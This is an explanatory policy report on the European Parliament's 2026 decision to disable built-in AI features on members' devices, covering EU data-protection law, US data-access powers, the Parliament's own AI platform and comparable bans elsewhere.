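The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and ordered it to map all transfers, including the type of data, recipient, country, purpose and safeguards. The Commission also had to tighten the contract and its technical controls. From 9 December 2024, it had to suspend all data flows to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision. The EDPS gave it nine months to comply with the suspension order so that it could keep doing its work.

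The suspension did not stop all data transfers to the United States, because the Commission had adopted an adequacy decision for certified American companies in July 2023. The EDPS criticised the lack of effective extra safeguards for transfers to the United States before then, but it did not find that sending data to an American company is always illegal.

The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, as Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance* reported. The Commission still filed a compliance report on 6 December 2024 and, after months of meetings with the EDPS, sent further documents on 3 July 2025. The head of the EDPS closed the case eight days later. Wiewiórowski (2025) wrote in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* that the Commission was "now in control of what happens" when it used the service.

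According to the letter, the Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and given Microsoft binding instructions. The contract now named the countries to which data could go. Microsoft had completed its EU Data Boundary and was moving more of its staff and data centres into the EU. Only EU or national law could require Microsoft to disclose data processed in the EEA, or to keep a request for such disclosure secret from the Commission.

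Some data could still leave the EU Data Boundary, which Wiewiórowski noted has exceptions. He accepted the use of Article 50's public-interest exception for occasional transfers to listed countries without an adequacy decision. The Commission had documented that such transfers were small and rare.

The closure was also not a general approval, because the EDPS had examined only certain provisions of the EUDPR and had not confirmed that the Commission complied with the rest (*European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance*, 2025). The Commission offered its improved contract terms to the other institutions, and the EDPS called on them to carry out similar assessments. The closure letter does not mention Copilot or any other AI feature, and Microsoft introduced flex routing only the following year.

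### Why an unknown data flow is a legal problem

The EDPS treated the Commission's failure to find out what data went where as an infringement in itself, because without that information the Commission could not judge which safeguards it needed. The EDPS did not have to prove that anyone had misused the data. The support desk's email described a very similar gap in knowledge. If the Parliament had left the features on, the EDPS could have used much the same reasoning against it.

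The two cases differ. The Commission used its office package for nearly all its work, under a contract it had negotiated. Some of the features that the Parliament disabled may send no personal data to anyone. The EDPS gave the Commission nine months because it could hardly function without the service. But the Parliament would have had a weaker claim to that much time, because MEPs had managed without AI summaries until recently.

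The case also shows how much work an assessment can take. The Commission needed 16 months from the decision to the closure of the case, even though it leads the EU institutions' contract negotiations with Microsoft. The improved terms would help the Parliament with Microsoft 365, but not with a writing assistant that comes with an Apple or Samsung tablet.

The EDPS gives institutions more specific advice in its guidance on generative AI, published in June 2024 and revised in October 2025. It asks them to define the purpose and legal basis first, settle who is the controller and who is the processor, and involve their data protection officer, the staff member who independently monitors compliance. They should carry out an impact assessment where the EUDPR requires one, and keep checking the system once it is in use. The 2025 revision added a checklist for this. The guidance does not tell institutions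 to avoid generative AI tools. In November 2025 the EDPS also published guidance on managing the risks of AI systems.

Much of the checklist depends on information that only the service provider has. The Parliament can decide why it wants email summaries, but it cannot tell from the tablet alone how long a company keeps the emails or which subcontractors handle them.

### How US authorities can demand data

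The EUDPR limits what the Parliament may send to an American company, but it does not bind the US government. US authorities have several ways to demand data, which differ in what they cover and whether a judge must approve them.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 concerns criminal investigations. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland and refused to give to American investigators. Microsoft won on appeal in 2016, but Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule. Providers under US jurisdiction must now hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store them. Investigators still need a legal order. To read the contents of an email, they normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

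Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the compulsory help of American companies. A court approves the programme once a year but does not issue a warrant for each target. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies use it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. MEPs and their correspondents are mostly foreigners outside the United States, so this basic definition does not exclude them, although the agencies must have a foreign intelligence purpose.

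Section 702 was in force when the Parliament switched off the features, but it was due to lapse at midnight on 12 June 2026. Democrats in Congress opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. McDaniel explained that collection can continue after a lapse until the court's annual authorisation runs out, and that companies must keep handing over material until then. Some lawmakers feared that companies would go to court and stop cooperating in the meantime. Both articles date from the day of the deadline, so neither shows whether Congress later renewed the law. If it did not, the last authorisation would expire by June 2027.

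An administrative subpoena is a demand that an agency issues without asking a judge. A company that receives one can refuse, and the agency then has to ask a court to enforce it. These subpoenas can normally obtain account details, such as a user's name, address and connection times, but not the text of emails. A subpoena could therefore help to identify an account's user without revealing the email that the user had asked the AI to summarise.

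Press reports linked the Parliament's decision to subpoenas of this kind. *European Parliament blocks AI on lawmakers' devices, citing security risks* (Whittaker, 2026) mentioned the US Department of Homeland Security's demands for data about critics of the Trump administration, and Computing noted that no judge had approved the requests that companies reportedly complied with. These cases are evidence that companies sometimes hand over political critics' data without a court order, but neither article reports that the department sought data about an EU institution.

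In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had bugged EU offices. The report made it more plausible that American agencies would want MEPs' emails. But bugging an office does not require a cloud company's help, so the report did not show that the agencies had used the CLOUD Act or section 702 to get emails from an AI service.

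EU law offers some protection against foreign disclosure orders. Article 49 of the EUDPR does not recognise a foreign court's order to disclose data unless the order rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A protocol to the EU treaties also makes the Union's archives inviolable, but the United States is not a party to it. A company could therefore face an American order to hand over an email and a European rule against doing so. The Parliament could object and perhaps take the company to court, but it might never learn of the order if US law required secrecy.

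### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The adequacy decision of July 2023 rests on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which American companies join by publicly committing to its data protection rules. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026. If a service provider has joined for the type of data in question, the Parliament can send data to it without standard contract clauses. The Parliament still needs a processor contract and adequate security, and the transfer must serve one of the Parliament's own tasks.

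The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled the two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought both cases. The US government responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which set new limits on intelligence gathering. It also created the Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*.

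Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul the adequacy decision. He argued that the review court depended on the US executive and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found that safeguards, including the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, sufficiently protected their independence, as Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025) explains. It also held that court review after the data had been collected in bulk was enough.

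The General Court assessed US law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in 2023, so its ruling does not cover later changes. Bossi Malafosse notes in *Appeal seeking annulment of the Data Privacy Framework dismissed* that the Commission must keep monitoring US law and can suspend, amend or repeal the decision if the protections weaken.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The notice, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out four grounds. Latombe still disputes the judges' independence and objects to the lack of prior approval for bulk collection. He also argues that the review court is not a tribunal "established by law", and that the US president should not be able to secretly add to the permitted aims of bulk collection. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, according to Duball.

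By then there was also a dispute about the independence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC member without cause. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, urged the European Commission to review the framework because the adequacy decision refers to the FTC's independence. Schrems's organisation, noyb, went further in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, and Schrems was preparing a new challenge.

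The officials who run the framework were more confident. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce the companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the judgment mainly affected the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. This matters for the Parliament because the FTC does not decide whether an intelligence agency may read an MEP's email. But the Court of Justice could annul the whole decision if it found one essential part inadequate.

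Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework "politically fragile", but it was valid law in February 2026 and still was in November. DigiconAsia's report that AI tools could not meet the requirements for sending data abroad was too broad, because a transfer to a certified company could have been lawful under the framework. The Parliament first had to know, however, that the company was receiving the data.

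### What data centres and encryption can protect

Storing data in Europe reduces the number of transfers that need a legal ground and brings the servers under European supervision. The CLOUD Act can still apply, because it covers any data the company controls, wherever they are stored.

In June 2025, the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's approval. Carniaux replied under oath that he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* argues that the EDPS's closure of the Commission's case a few weeks later contradicts this testimony.

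Wiewiórowski concluded that the Commission had ensured that Microsoft would disclose data processed in the EEA only if EU or national law required it. A contract can forbid other disclosures and allow the Commission to bring a claim against Microsoft if they happen, but it cannot cancel an American court order. The EDPS assessed whether the Commission had taken the measures EU law requires, while the senators wanted to know whether those measures could fail.

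Encryption helps keep data from the authorities only if the company does not have the key. Companies can encrypt an email in transit and the copies on the server's disks (encryption at rest). In an ordinary cloud service, the company can decrypt both, so it can give the authorities readable text.

Some customers keep their encryption keys in their own systems. If US authorities demand a stored file, the provider can hand over only unreadable data. This works for archives and backups but not for AI summaries, because the model has to process the email's text, so the customer must either release the key or send the text in readable form. With Microsoft's Double Key Encryption, for example, the customer holds one of the two keys needed to open a document, and Copilot cannot summarise documents protected this way.

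In recommendations of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board considered cloud companies that need readable data and work in a country whose authorities have excessive access to the data. The board could not think of any technical measure that would solve this problem. For certified American companies, the Data Privacy Framework has since removed the legal need for such extra measures. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, the Parliament would face the same difficulty again.

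Apple's Private Cloud Compute offers partial protection because its servers are designed not to keep emails, so authorities with an order for stored emails should obtain little from them. Copilot saves prompts and answers, so there is more for the authorities to demand. American courts have not settled how far the government can force a company to weaken its protections. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock an iPhone, but dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

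### Which duties apply to the summarised email

Suppose the MEP's email comes from a constituent who describes an illness and asks for help with a medical bill. If the tablet summarizes the email without sending anything out, the Parliament must still protect the data on the device, but it needs no processor contract or ground for a transfer. If the tablet sends the email to a company's server in the EEA, the Parliament needs either a processor contract with that company or a justification for giving it the data as a separate controller. If the server is in the United States, the transfer rules also apply.

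The Parliament had not finished working out which of these cases applied to each feature, so it would have struggled to prove that it met its duties.

| Duty under the EUDPR | What the Parliament would have to show | Could it do so in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Only necessary data (Article 27) | That the server needed the email | Doubtful, since the desk thought devices could do some of the work |
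| Processor contract (Article 29) | Terms covering the feature, the data and any subcontractors | Unknown, since no contract is public |
| Records (Article 31) | Types of data and recipients, and any transfers abroad | Not fully |
| Security (Article 33) | Protection that matches the risk | Not for data it had not identified |
| Impact assessment (Article 39), if the risk is high | A systematic description of the processing and its risks | Not fully |
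| Transfers (Articles 46 to 50) | The country, the recipient and the legal ground | Not for unidentified transfers |

The Parliament may still have complied with the law, since a feature may have sent no data off the device, or a provider may have handled every email under an adequate contract. But Article 26 requires the controller to demonstrate compliance, and merely assuming that a provider handled the data properly would not have satisfied the EDPS.

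After turning the features off, the Parliament no longer had to justify new data transfers through them. But if MEPs had already used the features to summarise emails, the Parliament would still have to account for the data the providers received before 16 February and any copies they kept.

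## What AI tools has the Parliament offered its members instead?

The Parliament is building its own AI platform, the EPGenAI Hub, which lets MEPs and staff choose between models on the Parliament's systems and models that outside companies run. It hoped to open the hub in September 2026 but was still developing it in early November.

The hub is meant to stop people from pasting parliamentary texts into public chatbots. It does not directly replace the features that the Parliament disabled in February. No report describes it as restoring the summary button in a tablet's email app, so an MEP who wanted to summarize an email would presumably have to copy the text into the hub.

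### AI in the Parliament's daily work

The Next Web reported that by July 2026 about 2,100 people at the Parliament, roughly 20% of staff, were using AI every day. That implies a total of about 10,500 people. Even if the total included all 720 MEPs, they would make up only 7% of it, so the figure is weak evidence of how many MEPs use AI.

It is also unclear how the Parliament got the number. An IT department can count who logs in to the tools it supplies, but it would have to ask people whether they use ChatGPT on their own phones. If the count covers only the supplied tools, the real number of users is higher.

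The Parliament supplied some AI tools before the hub. COSAC, a conference of the EU affairs committees of national parliaments and the European Parliament, asked its members about AI in early 2026. Of the 36 respondents in COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, only the European Parliament and the Finnish parliament reported using both bought-in and in-house tools. The European Parliament used them for research, translation, and drafting or summarising documents. It did not report using AI to analyse legislative proposals, and no respondent used it to manage letters from citizens.

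The Parliament named a lack of tools suited to parliamentary work as one of the main difficulties. It was also one of seven respondents that lacked a formal AI policy or ethical framework, or had trouble adopting one.

Some MEPs wanted to use AI more. In January, less than three weeks before the IT department turned off the built-in features, the Legal Affairs Committee broadly supported a report by Jörgen Warborn of the centre-right EPP group, according to Europe.Table's *EU legislation* (2026). The report called for the use of AI tools in EU lawmaking.

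### The trouble with AI-written amendments

MEPs can propose hundreds of amendments to a single draft law. The Parliament works in 24 official languages, so each amendment creates work for translators.

At a meeting in July, several committee chairs complained that MEPs and their assistants were relying on AI to write amendments and other legislative texts. The Next Web listed the signs they had noticed:

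- a surge in the number of amendments that needed translation;
- drafting styles that readers recognised as typical of AI;
- occasional references to laws that do not exist.

The citations of nonexistent laws are the best evidence of AI use, because people rarely invent a law by accident, while language models are known to produce convincing references to texts that don't exist. The number of amendments can rise for other reasons, such as a controversial bill, and no report gives figures for the increase. Recognising an AI's style is largely a matter of impression.

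Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general and most senior official, described a more serious error at an event on 4 November. An MEP had asked an AI tool for legal advice and got a wrong answer, which the Parliament's lawyers spent two days refuting. The tool was ChatGPT, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*. Chiocchetti described only this case and did not say how often such errors happen. The extra work fell to the lawyers, because the MEP could get the advice in minutes but they had to check it against the law.

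Brando Benifei, a Socialist MEP who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, said the Parliament "has not been immune to AI slop". Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP from the liberal Renew group, said some colleagues were clearly using AI for questions, speeches and amendments. He understood why, given the workload, but regarded these tasks as "core democratic functions" that voters had elected MEPs to perform.

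The hub mainly addresses the confidentiality concerns in the support desk's February email, rather than these complaints about the quality of the Parliament's work. Running a model on the Parliament's own servers can keep a draft amendment away from outside companies, but the model can still cite a law that does not exist. No report mentions the hub checking its answers against the EU's database of laws.

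### What the EPGenAI Hub contains

The hub is for MEPs, their assistants and the Parliament's staff, according to Monitor's *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* (2026). By July the Parliament had shown a test version at workshops, including one that promised to help people "work smarter and faster". The developers recommended it for "everyday practical tasks", according to dev.ua's *The European Parliament is launching its own AI platform*.

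The July reports name five models or services. Three run on the Parliament's own systems:

- Llama, from the American company Meta;
- GPT-OSS, from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT;
- Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral.

The other two, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, run on outside servers. Claude Sonnet comes from Anthropic, which is also American.

The first three are open-weight models, meaning their developers publish the parameters for others to download. The Parliament can run such a model on its own servers without contacting the developer. If an MEP gives GPT-OSS a confidential email there, OpenAI does not receive it. With ChatGPT, customers have to send their text to OpenAI, because it does not publish the parameters of its most powerful models. Monitor reports that the hub reaches ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet through external calls, so it passes the user's request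 to an outside service and returns the answer.

The hub can also offer larger models than a tablet's memory could hold, because they run on the Parliament's servers. The email still leaves the tablet, but it stays within the Parliament's systems, where much of the MEP's correspondence probably is already.

Users choose a model according to how sensitive the task is. An MEP's assistant could use Claude Sonnet to summarize a bill that the Commission had already published. The assistant would use one of the internal models for a constituent's letter about an illness, or for a negotiating position that the MEP's group had not yet made public.

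This arrangement depends on the user's judgement. The reports do not mention any mechanism that stops users from sending out sensitive documents. The Next Web describes the outside services as more powerful, so a user disappointed by an internal model's summary has a reason to try the same document in ChatGPT. The Parliament could reduce this risk by blocking documents with a confidentiality label, although the fault in Microsoft's Copilot early in 2026 showed that such labels can fail.

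### Where Llama runs

In November, Stanciuc wrote that the hub runs on the Parliament's own systems and is for sensitive work, and that commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama will "stay available for less sensitive tasks". Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, gave nearly the same account that month. Both list Llama with the commercial tools, whereas the July reports had listed it among the internal models.

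Meta publishes Llama's parameters, so the model could run in either place or both. The July version is more likely to be right about the test platform because it names specific models and where each one runs, while the November articles mention the hub only briefly at the end of stories on other topics. The number of outlets on each side does not help much, because most of the articles in both months draw on Politico's reporting.

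A second, more important difference is whether the hub includes ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. In July, both were options within it. The November articles could mean that the hub contains only internal models and that the commercial tools remain available separately, in which case a request to ChatGPT might not pass through any system that the Parliament controls. TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* supports the July version, since it describes the hub as combining the Parliament's infrastructure with external hosting. The Parliament may also have changed its plans between July and November, as its press service had said that the choice of models was under review.

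### Has the hub opened?

The hub is probably not available yet, at least not to everyone. The Parliament was testing it in July and could have begun the rollout "as early as September", according to The Next Web, but no report describes a firm commitment to that date.

On 5 and 6 November, Stanciuc, Le Monde Informatique and Kitson all wrote that the Parliament was still developing the hub. None of them mentioned a September launch or gave a new date. The hub had probably not opened to all MEPs by then, because the secretary-general's speech on AI in the Parliament's work would have been an obvious occasion to mention it, and the articles about that event would hardly have described the hub as unfinished. The Parliament could have given a limited group access without announcing it, and the people at the July workshops had at least seen the hub.

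For most of 2026, MEPs who had lost the built-in summariser could not rely on the hub as a replacement. They could use the tools the Parliament already had, use public chatbots, or read their emails in full.

### Does the hub contradict the switch-off?

In February the Parliament disabled built-in AI features because some of them sent data to outside companies. In July it was preparing to offer ChatGPT and Claude, which also do this. The support desk's objections to the built-in features had been more specific. It said that some of them used the cloud for tasks the device could have done, and that the Parliament did not yet know how much data the service providers received.

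The hub's internal models largely meet the first objection, because users no longer need an outside company for a simple summary. The second objection is also easier to address, because the Parliament's own platform would send the request and the Parliament could record which text went to which company and when. With a built-in feature, the device maker's software determines what is sent, and an update can change that.

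Users of the hub also know more about what they are sending. To consult Claude Sonnet, they have to open the platform, select the model and enter the text, whereas a built-in assistant may add other data to a request without the user noticing.

| Route for the email | Where the model runs | Who decides what goes out | What the Parliament can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in feature | On the device or the provider's servers | Mostly the feature's software | Whether the feature is on, and sometimes where it runs |
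| Internal model in the hub | The Parliament's own systems | Nothing goes to an outside AI company | The model, the stored data and access to both |
| ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet in the hub | Outside servers | The user, by choosing the model and the text | The contract, the records and the connection |
| ChatGPT opened by the user | OpenAI's servers | The user | Rules for staff, and advice for MEPs |

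The contract is the least certain of these advantages. A contract could forbid training on the Parliament's data and limit how long a provider stores it, but the Parliament has not published any terms for the hub. Outsiders therefore do not know whether OpenAI and Anthropic would keep the requests, or whether the servers would be in Europe.

Some of the risk remains regardless of the contract. The outside model has to process the email in plain text, and the companies behind both services are American, so US authorities may be able to demand any data they keep. A user who picks the wrong model can expose a confidential document as completely as a built-in feature could, though it would be easier to find out afterwards what had happened.

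The hub is therefore consistent with the reasons the support desk gave in February. It is much harder to reconcile with a general objection to American AI companies, which some press reports suggested was behind the switch-off. If the Parliament had considered any data transfer to those companies unacceptable, it would not have built a platform that offers two of their services. This is only indirect evidence about February, since different officials may have made the two decisions. The Parliament also appears to see some risk in the outside services, because it provides internal models for sensitive work.

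PCW Plus' *Saját AI-platformot kap az Európai Parlament* says the hub is meant to keep sensitive documents, draft laws and internal information out of uncontrolled public chatbots without stopping people from using AI. The February decision also left people able to use AI, since it did not block most third-party AI apps. The Commission made a similar choice earlier with its own platform, GPT@EC.

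### What staff and MEPs may do with AI

The Parliament has had AI rules for its staff since April 2024. Staff must label work they have produced or changed with AI as "AI-assisted", and they may not put sensitive information into public AI tools. TechRadar reports that this ban covers AI tools in general, while The Next Web limits it to public ones. The Next Web's version fits better with the hub, because a general ban would rule out the sensitive work for which the Parliament is providing internal models. The Parliament is now revising the rules.

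MEPs have no such duty, so they can table an amendment, ask a parliamentary question or give a speech without saying that AI wrote it. Their assistants do much of the drafting, and the committee chairs mentioned them alongside MEPs, but it is unclear from the reports whether the staff rules apply to them. If the rules do apply, an assistant might have to label a draft that the MEP could then submit without the label.

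The AI Act does little to fill this gap. Benifei said that MEPs should "lead by example" as the Act's transparency rules take effect. Article 50 requires organisations and professionals to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An MEP who reads an AI-written amendment and tables it would probably be exempt, if the article covers amendments at all.

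The committee chairs asked the secretary-general in July to draw up guidelines for MEPs. They learned that the task might instead fall to the Constitutional Affairs Committee, which handles changes to the Parliament's rules of procedure.

By November the administration had taken on at least part of the work. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, told the event on 4 November that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace a constructive exchange with a colleague, and that AI-assisted legal research cannot replace an MEP's own judgement. Metsola also wanted the public to know when lawmakers have used AI, so that voters can hold them to account. Chiocchetti announced that the administration would soon present new guidelines to the Parliament's leadership, based on three principles:

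- be open about the use of AI;
- never put sensitive files into a public tool;
- check all work before it goes out.

The first two resemble the existing staff rules. The third responds to the invented laws and the wrong legal advice. Chiocchetti said MEPs must remain responsible for drafting and reviewing laws, but also saw a use for AI in helping staff sort through thousands of amendments. If AI has made amendments easier to write, the administration may come to need AI to keep up with them.

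According to Kitson's article, the administration was still working on the new guidelines, although a subheading says they "require strict verification and disclosure". There is no public sign that the leadership has adopted them since.

### Why the Parliament cannot simply instruct its members

The secretary-general runs the administration and can give its staff binding instructions. MEPs are elected rather than employed, and EU law protects their freedom to act without instructions from anyone, so the administration can only advise them on how to write an amendment.

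The Parliament as a whole can bind its members through its rules of procedure, which already cover matters such as speaking time, amendments and conduct. To change these rules, the Constitutional Affairs Committee would normally prepare a text, and a majority of all MEPs, at least 361 of the 720, would then have to approve it, regardless of turnout. MEPs would therefore be voting on whether they themselves must disclose their use of AI.

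They would also have to decide what counts as use. An Irish MEP from the Fianna Fáil party tried to do this in proposed guidelines, reported in The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026). The guidelines restrict the use of AI for deciding how to vote and for drafting speeches, letters to constituents, quotes for press releases, opinion pieces and parliamentary questions. But the same document allows AI to "assist" in drafting questions, amendments, briefings and correspondence, and to summarise public documents or suggest policy options.

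Questions and correspondence therefore appear on both lists. The lists are presumably meant to separate writing a text from helping with it, but the two are hard to tell apart. An MEP might ask a chatbot for three questions about fishing quotas, choose one and change a few words. A rule requiring disclosure of any AI assistance would be clearer, but it would cover so many documents that readers might learn very little from the label.

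Enforcement would be difficult too. The Parliament could check an amendment's legal citations against the legal database, but if they are correct, it has no reliable way to prove that an MEP used AI. The rule against putting sensitive files into public tools is also hard to enforce, especially on an MEP's own phone. The hub may be more effective than a prohibition if it is good enough that people prefer it to public tools.

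### Depending less on American technology

While the Parliament was preparing the hub, it was under pressure to rely less on American companies. A group of MEPs had called on it in November 2025 to replace Microsoft's software with a European alternative. In June 2026 the Parliament replaced Google with the French company Qwant as the default search engine on the computers of MEPs and staff, dev.ua reported.

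Changing a default search engine is a small step compared with leaving Microsoft. Users can learn a new search page quickly and can normally still open Google. Replacing Microsoft would affect the email, documents and meetings on which the whole institution depends. The reports on the hub and on the November events do not mention a decision to replace Microsoft.

The hub does not fit easily with this policy. Four of the five models and services named in July, including both outside services, come from American companies. The Next Web called this "an awkward contradiction", and dev.ua made a similar point.

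The criticism is fair, but it treats two kinds of dependence as one. When the Parliament runs Llama on its own servers, Meta receives none of its documents and cannot switch the model off remotely. The Parliament still relies on Meta for better versions and would have to find another model if Meta stopped releasing them, but it could keep using its current copy in the meantime. With ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the text and can change or withdraw the service. The security of an MEP's emails therefore depends more on where the model runs than on where its developer is based.

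The press service told reporters in July that open-source and European "sovereign" models were becoming available through cloud companies that had recently signed contracts with the Commission. The Parliament could use these models to replace some of the American options. But a European cloud company would still be an outside provider, so most of the same data protection duties would apply.

On 12 November, MEPs adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). In it, they call for European AI tools to have priority, particularly within the EU institutions, and for "strategic autonomy" in AI technology as a whole. They support using AI in lawmaking, for instance to evaluate and simplify legislation, but insist on human oversight and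 reject purely automated political decisions.

The resolution began in the Constitutional Affairs Committee. Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, an EPP member, was due to present the draft at a meeting with national parliamentarians on 14 April, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026). The same committee would handle any binding AI rules for MEPs, but press coverage of the resolution does not mention any duty for them to disclose their AI use. The text proposes a "European Parliament AI observatory", which would need no additional budget and would help committees to evaluate AI laws and study the effects of AI on democracy. Its reported tasks do not include monitoring how MEPs write their amendments.

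A resolution of this kind expresses a political position and does not oblige the administration to drop ChatGPT or Claude from its plans. Giving priority to European tools also still allows others. But 405 votes are more than the 361 needed to change the rules of procedure, and they will make it harder for the administration to justify a hub whose only European model is Mistral Small.

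## How have other institutions handled the same risk?

Other institutions had blocked software to protect their data before the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features in 2026. In 2023 the EU's main institutions barred TikTok from work devices, and the Commission declined to say what would make it lift its ban. The US House of Representatives blocked Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. About a year and a half later, it announced that staff would get a version with stronger data protections.

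### The TikTok bans of 2023

On 23 February 2023 the European Commission ordered its staff to remove TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from their work devices. The order also covered private phones enrolled in the Commission's mobile service for work use. The Commission had more than 32,000 staff, according to Euronews (2023). According to Table.Media's *EU Commission bans TikTok from staff phones* (2023), this was the first time EU officials had been told to keep a particular app off their devices.

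The European Commission enforced the order by cutting off access to work apps, according to its internal note *for your information* (2023). From 15 March, anyone who still had TikTok on an enrolled phone would lose work email and Skype for Business on that phone. Staff could keep TikTok on a private phone or read work email there, but not both. The Parliament attached no such condition to its 2026 advice about AI on private devices.

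The Commission said it banned TikTok to protect against "data collection by third parties", which attackers might exploit. Its note does not mention China, although *European Parliament latest EU body to ban TikTok from staff phones* (2023) describes concerns that the Chinese government could harvest users' data, an intention Beijing denied. TikTok offered a security briefing, but the Commission replied that it saw no need for one at that point. Its spokespeople called the ban temporary but, SecurityWeek reported, would not say what had triggered it or what would end it.

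The Council issued a similar ban the same week. The Parliament followed on 28 February, announcing a ban from 20 March "in alignment with other institutions" (Xu, Brennan and Frater, 2023, *EU bans TikTok from official devices across all three government institutions*). The Parliament's IT department told about 8,000 employees that it would also block the TikTok website on the Parliament's network, according to Daily Sabah. The Parliament only "strongly recommended" that MEPs and staff delete the app from their private devices.

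The Parliament gave similar reasons for its 2023 and 2026 measures. It worried both times that outside companies could receive its data, but did not allege a leak.

But the technical work was very different. TikTok is one app from one owner, so an administrator can check whether a phone has it, remove it and block its website. A built-in summariser usually isn't a separate app that an administrator can remove. It may appear in the email program, the browser and the notes app, each with its own setting. The device maker can also add another with the next update.

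The US House went further than the EU institutions by targeting all apps from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. From 15 August 2024 it blocked and removed them, including the video editor CapCut and the workplace app Lark, according to Roll Call's *House to block, remove ByteDance apps from official devices* (2024). The House could work from a list of one company's products, whereas the Parliament in 2026 had to check every product on its devices for certain functions.

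### How the US House came to block Copilot

The House began in June 2023 by allowing one chatbot under tight conditions. Catherine Szpindor, the chief administrative officer, set them out in Szpindor's notice *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data* (2023):

- offices could use only ChatGPT Plus, the version that cost $20 a month;
- they could experiment with it but not make it part of their regular work;
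- they could not paste in any block of text that was not already public;
- they had to turn on privacy settings, which were off by default, so that OpenAI would not keep their chat history or use it to improve its model.

The House gave 200 staff members licences for the tool in return for reports on how they used it, and collected more than 200 examples. The Committee on House Administration (2024), which oversees the chamber's internal services, described the trial in its final report on AI for that Congress.

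The committee also reviewed the House's software suppliers and realised that AI was "already saturating operations within the House". Staff could use AI without visiting a chatbot's website because suppliers were adding it to programs the House had already approved. The Parliament's IT department faced much the same problem in 2026. The House committee responded by paying more attention to software purchases, where the House could ask about AI before signing a contract.

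On 29 March 2024, Szpindor banned House staff from using Microsoft's Copilot. The House's cybersecurity office had judged it a risk because of "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to Axios' *Scoop: Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024). IT staff were to remove Copilot from all House Windows devices and block it. The 2023 notice had already excluded every language model except ChatGPT Plus, so the main change was that the House now enforced the rule technically.

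The US House's block on Copilot is the closest precedent for the Parliament's decision. In both cases, an IT service blocked AI tools on managed devices because they could send official data to an outside company's servers. The House had an easier test because it kept a list of approved cloud services. It could reject Copilot for using an unapproved one without first measuring how much data went there. The Parliament's support desk, by contrast, said it was still assessing the data flows.

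The House also said from the start that it might allow a different version of Copilot. Szpindor's office told Axios that the ban applied to the commercial version and that the office would evaluate the version Microsoft was preparing for governments. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024) reported that Szpindor told staff about the planned review five days after the ban.

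### How Copilot returned

The House announced a general AI policy on 19 September 2024. Staff could now propose AI tools or uses, and officials would assess each proposal according to its risk. They could approve some uses quickly, such as AI that supports assistive technology for people with disabilities, and forbid others, such as deepfakes made without the consent of the person shown. The committee planned to review the policy at least once a year. NOTUS reported that officials cleared ChatGPT Pro for House devices that month, while Copilot was still under consideration.

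Technical staff at the US House began testing Copilot in June 2025. On 17 September, Speaker Mike Johnson announced a one-year pilot with up to 6,000 licences. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that early adopters and leadership staff would get access first, followed by a limited number of people in each office. The House promised "heightened legal and data protections" but did not explain them in the announcement.

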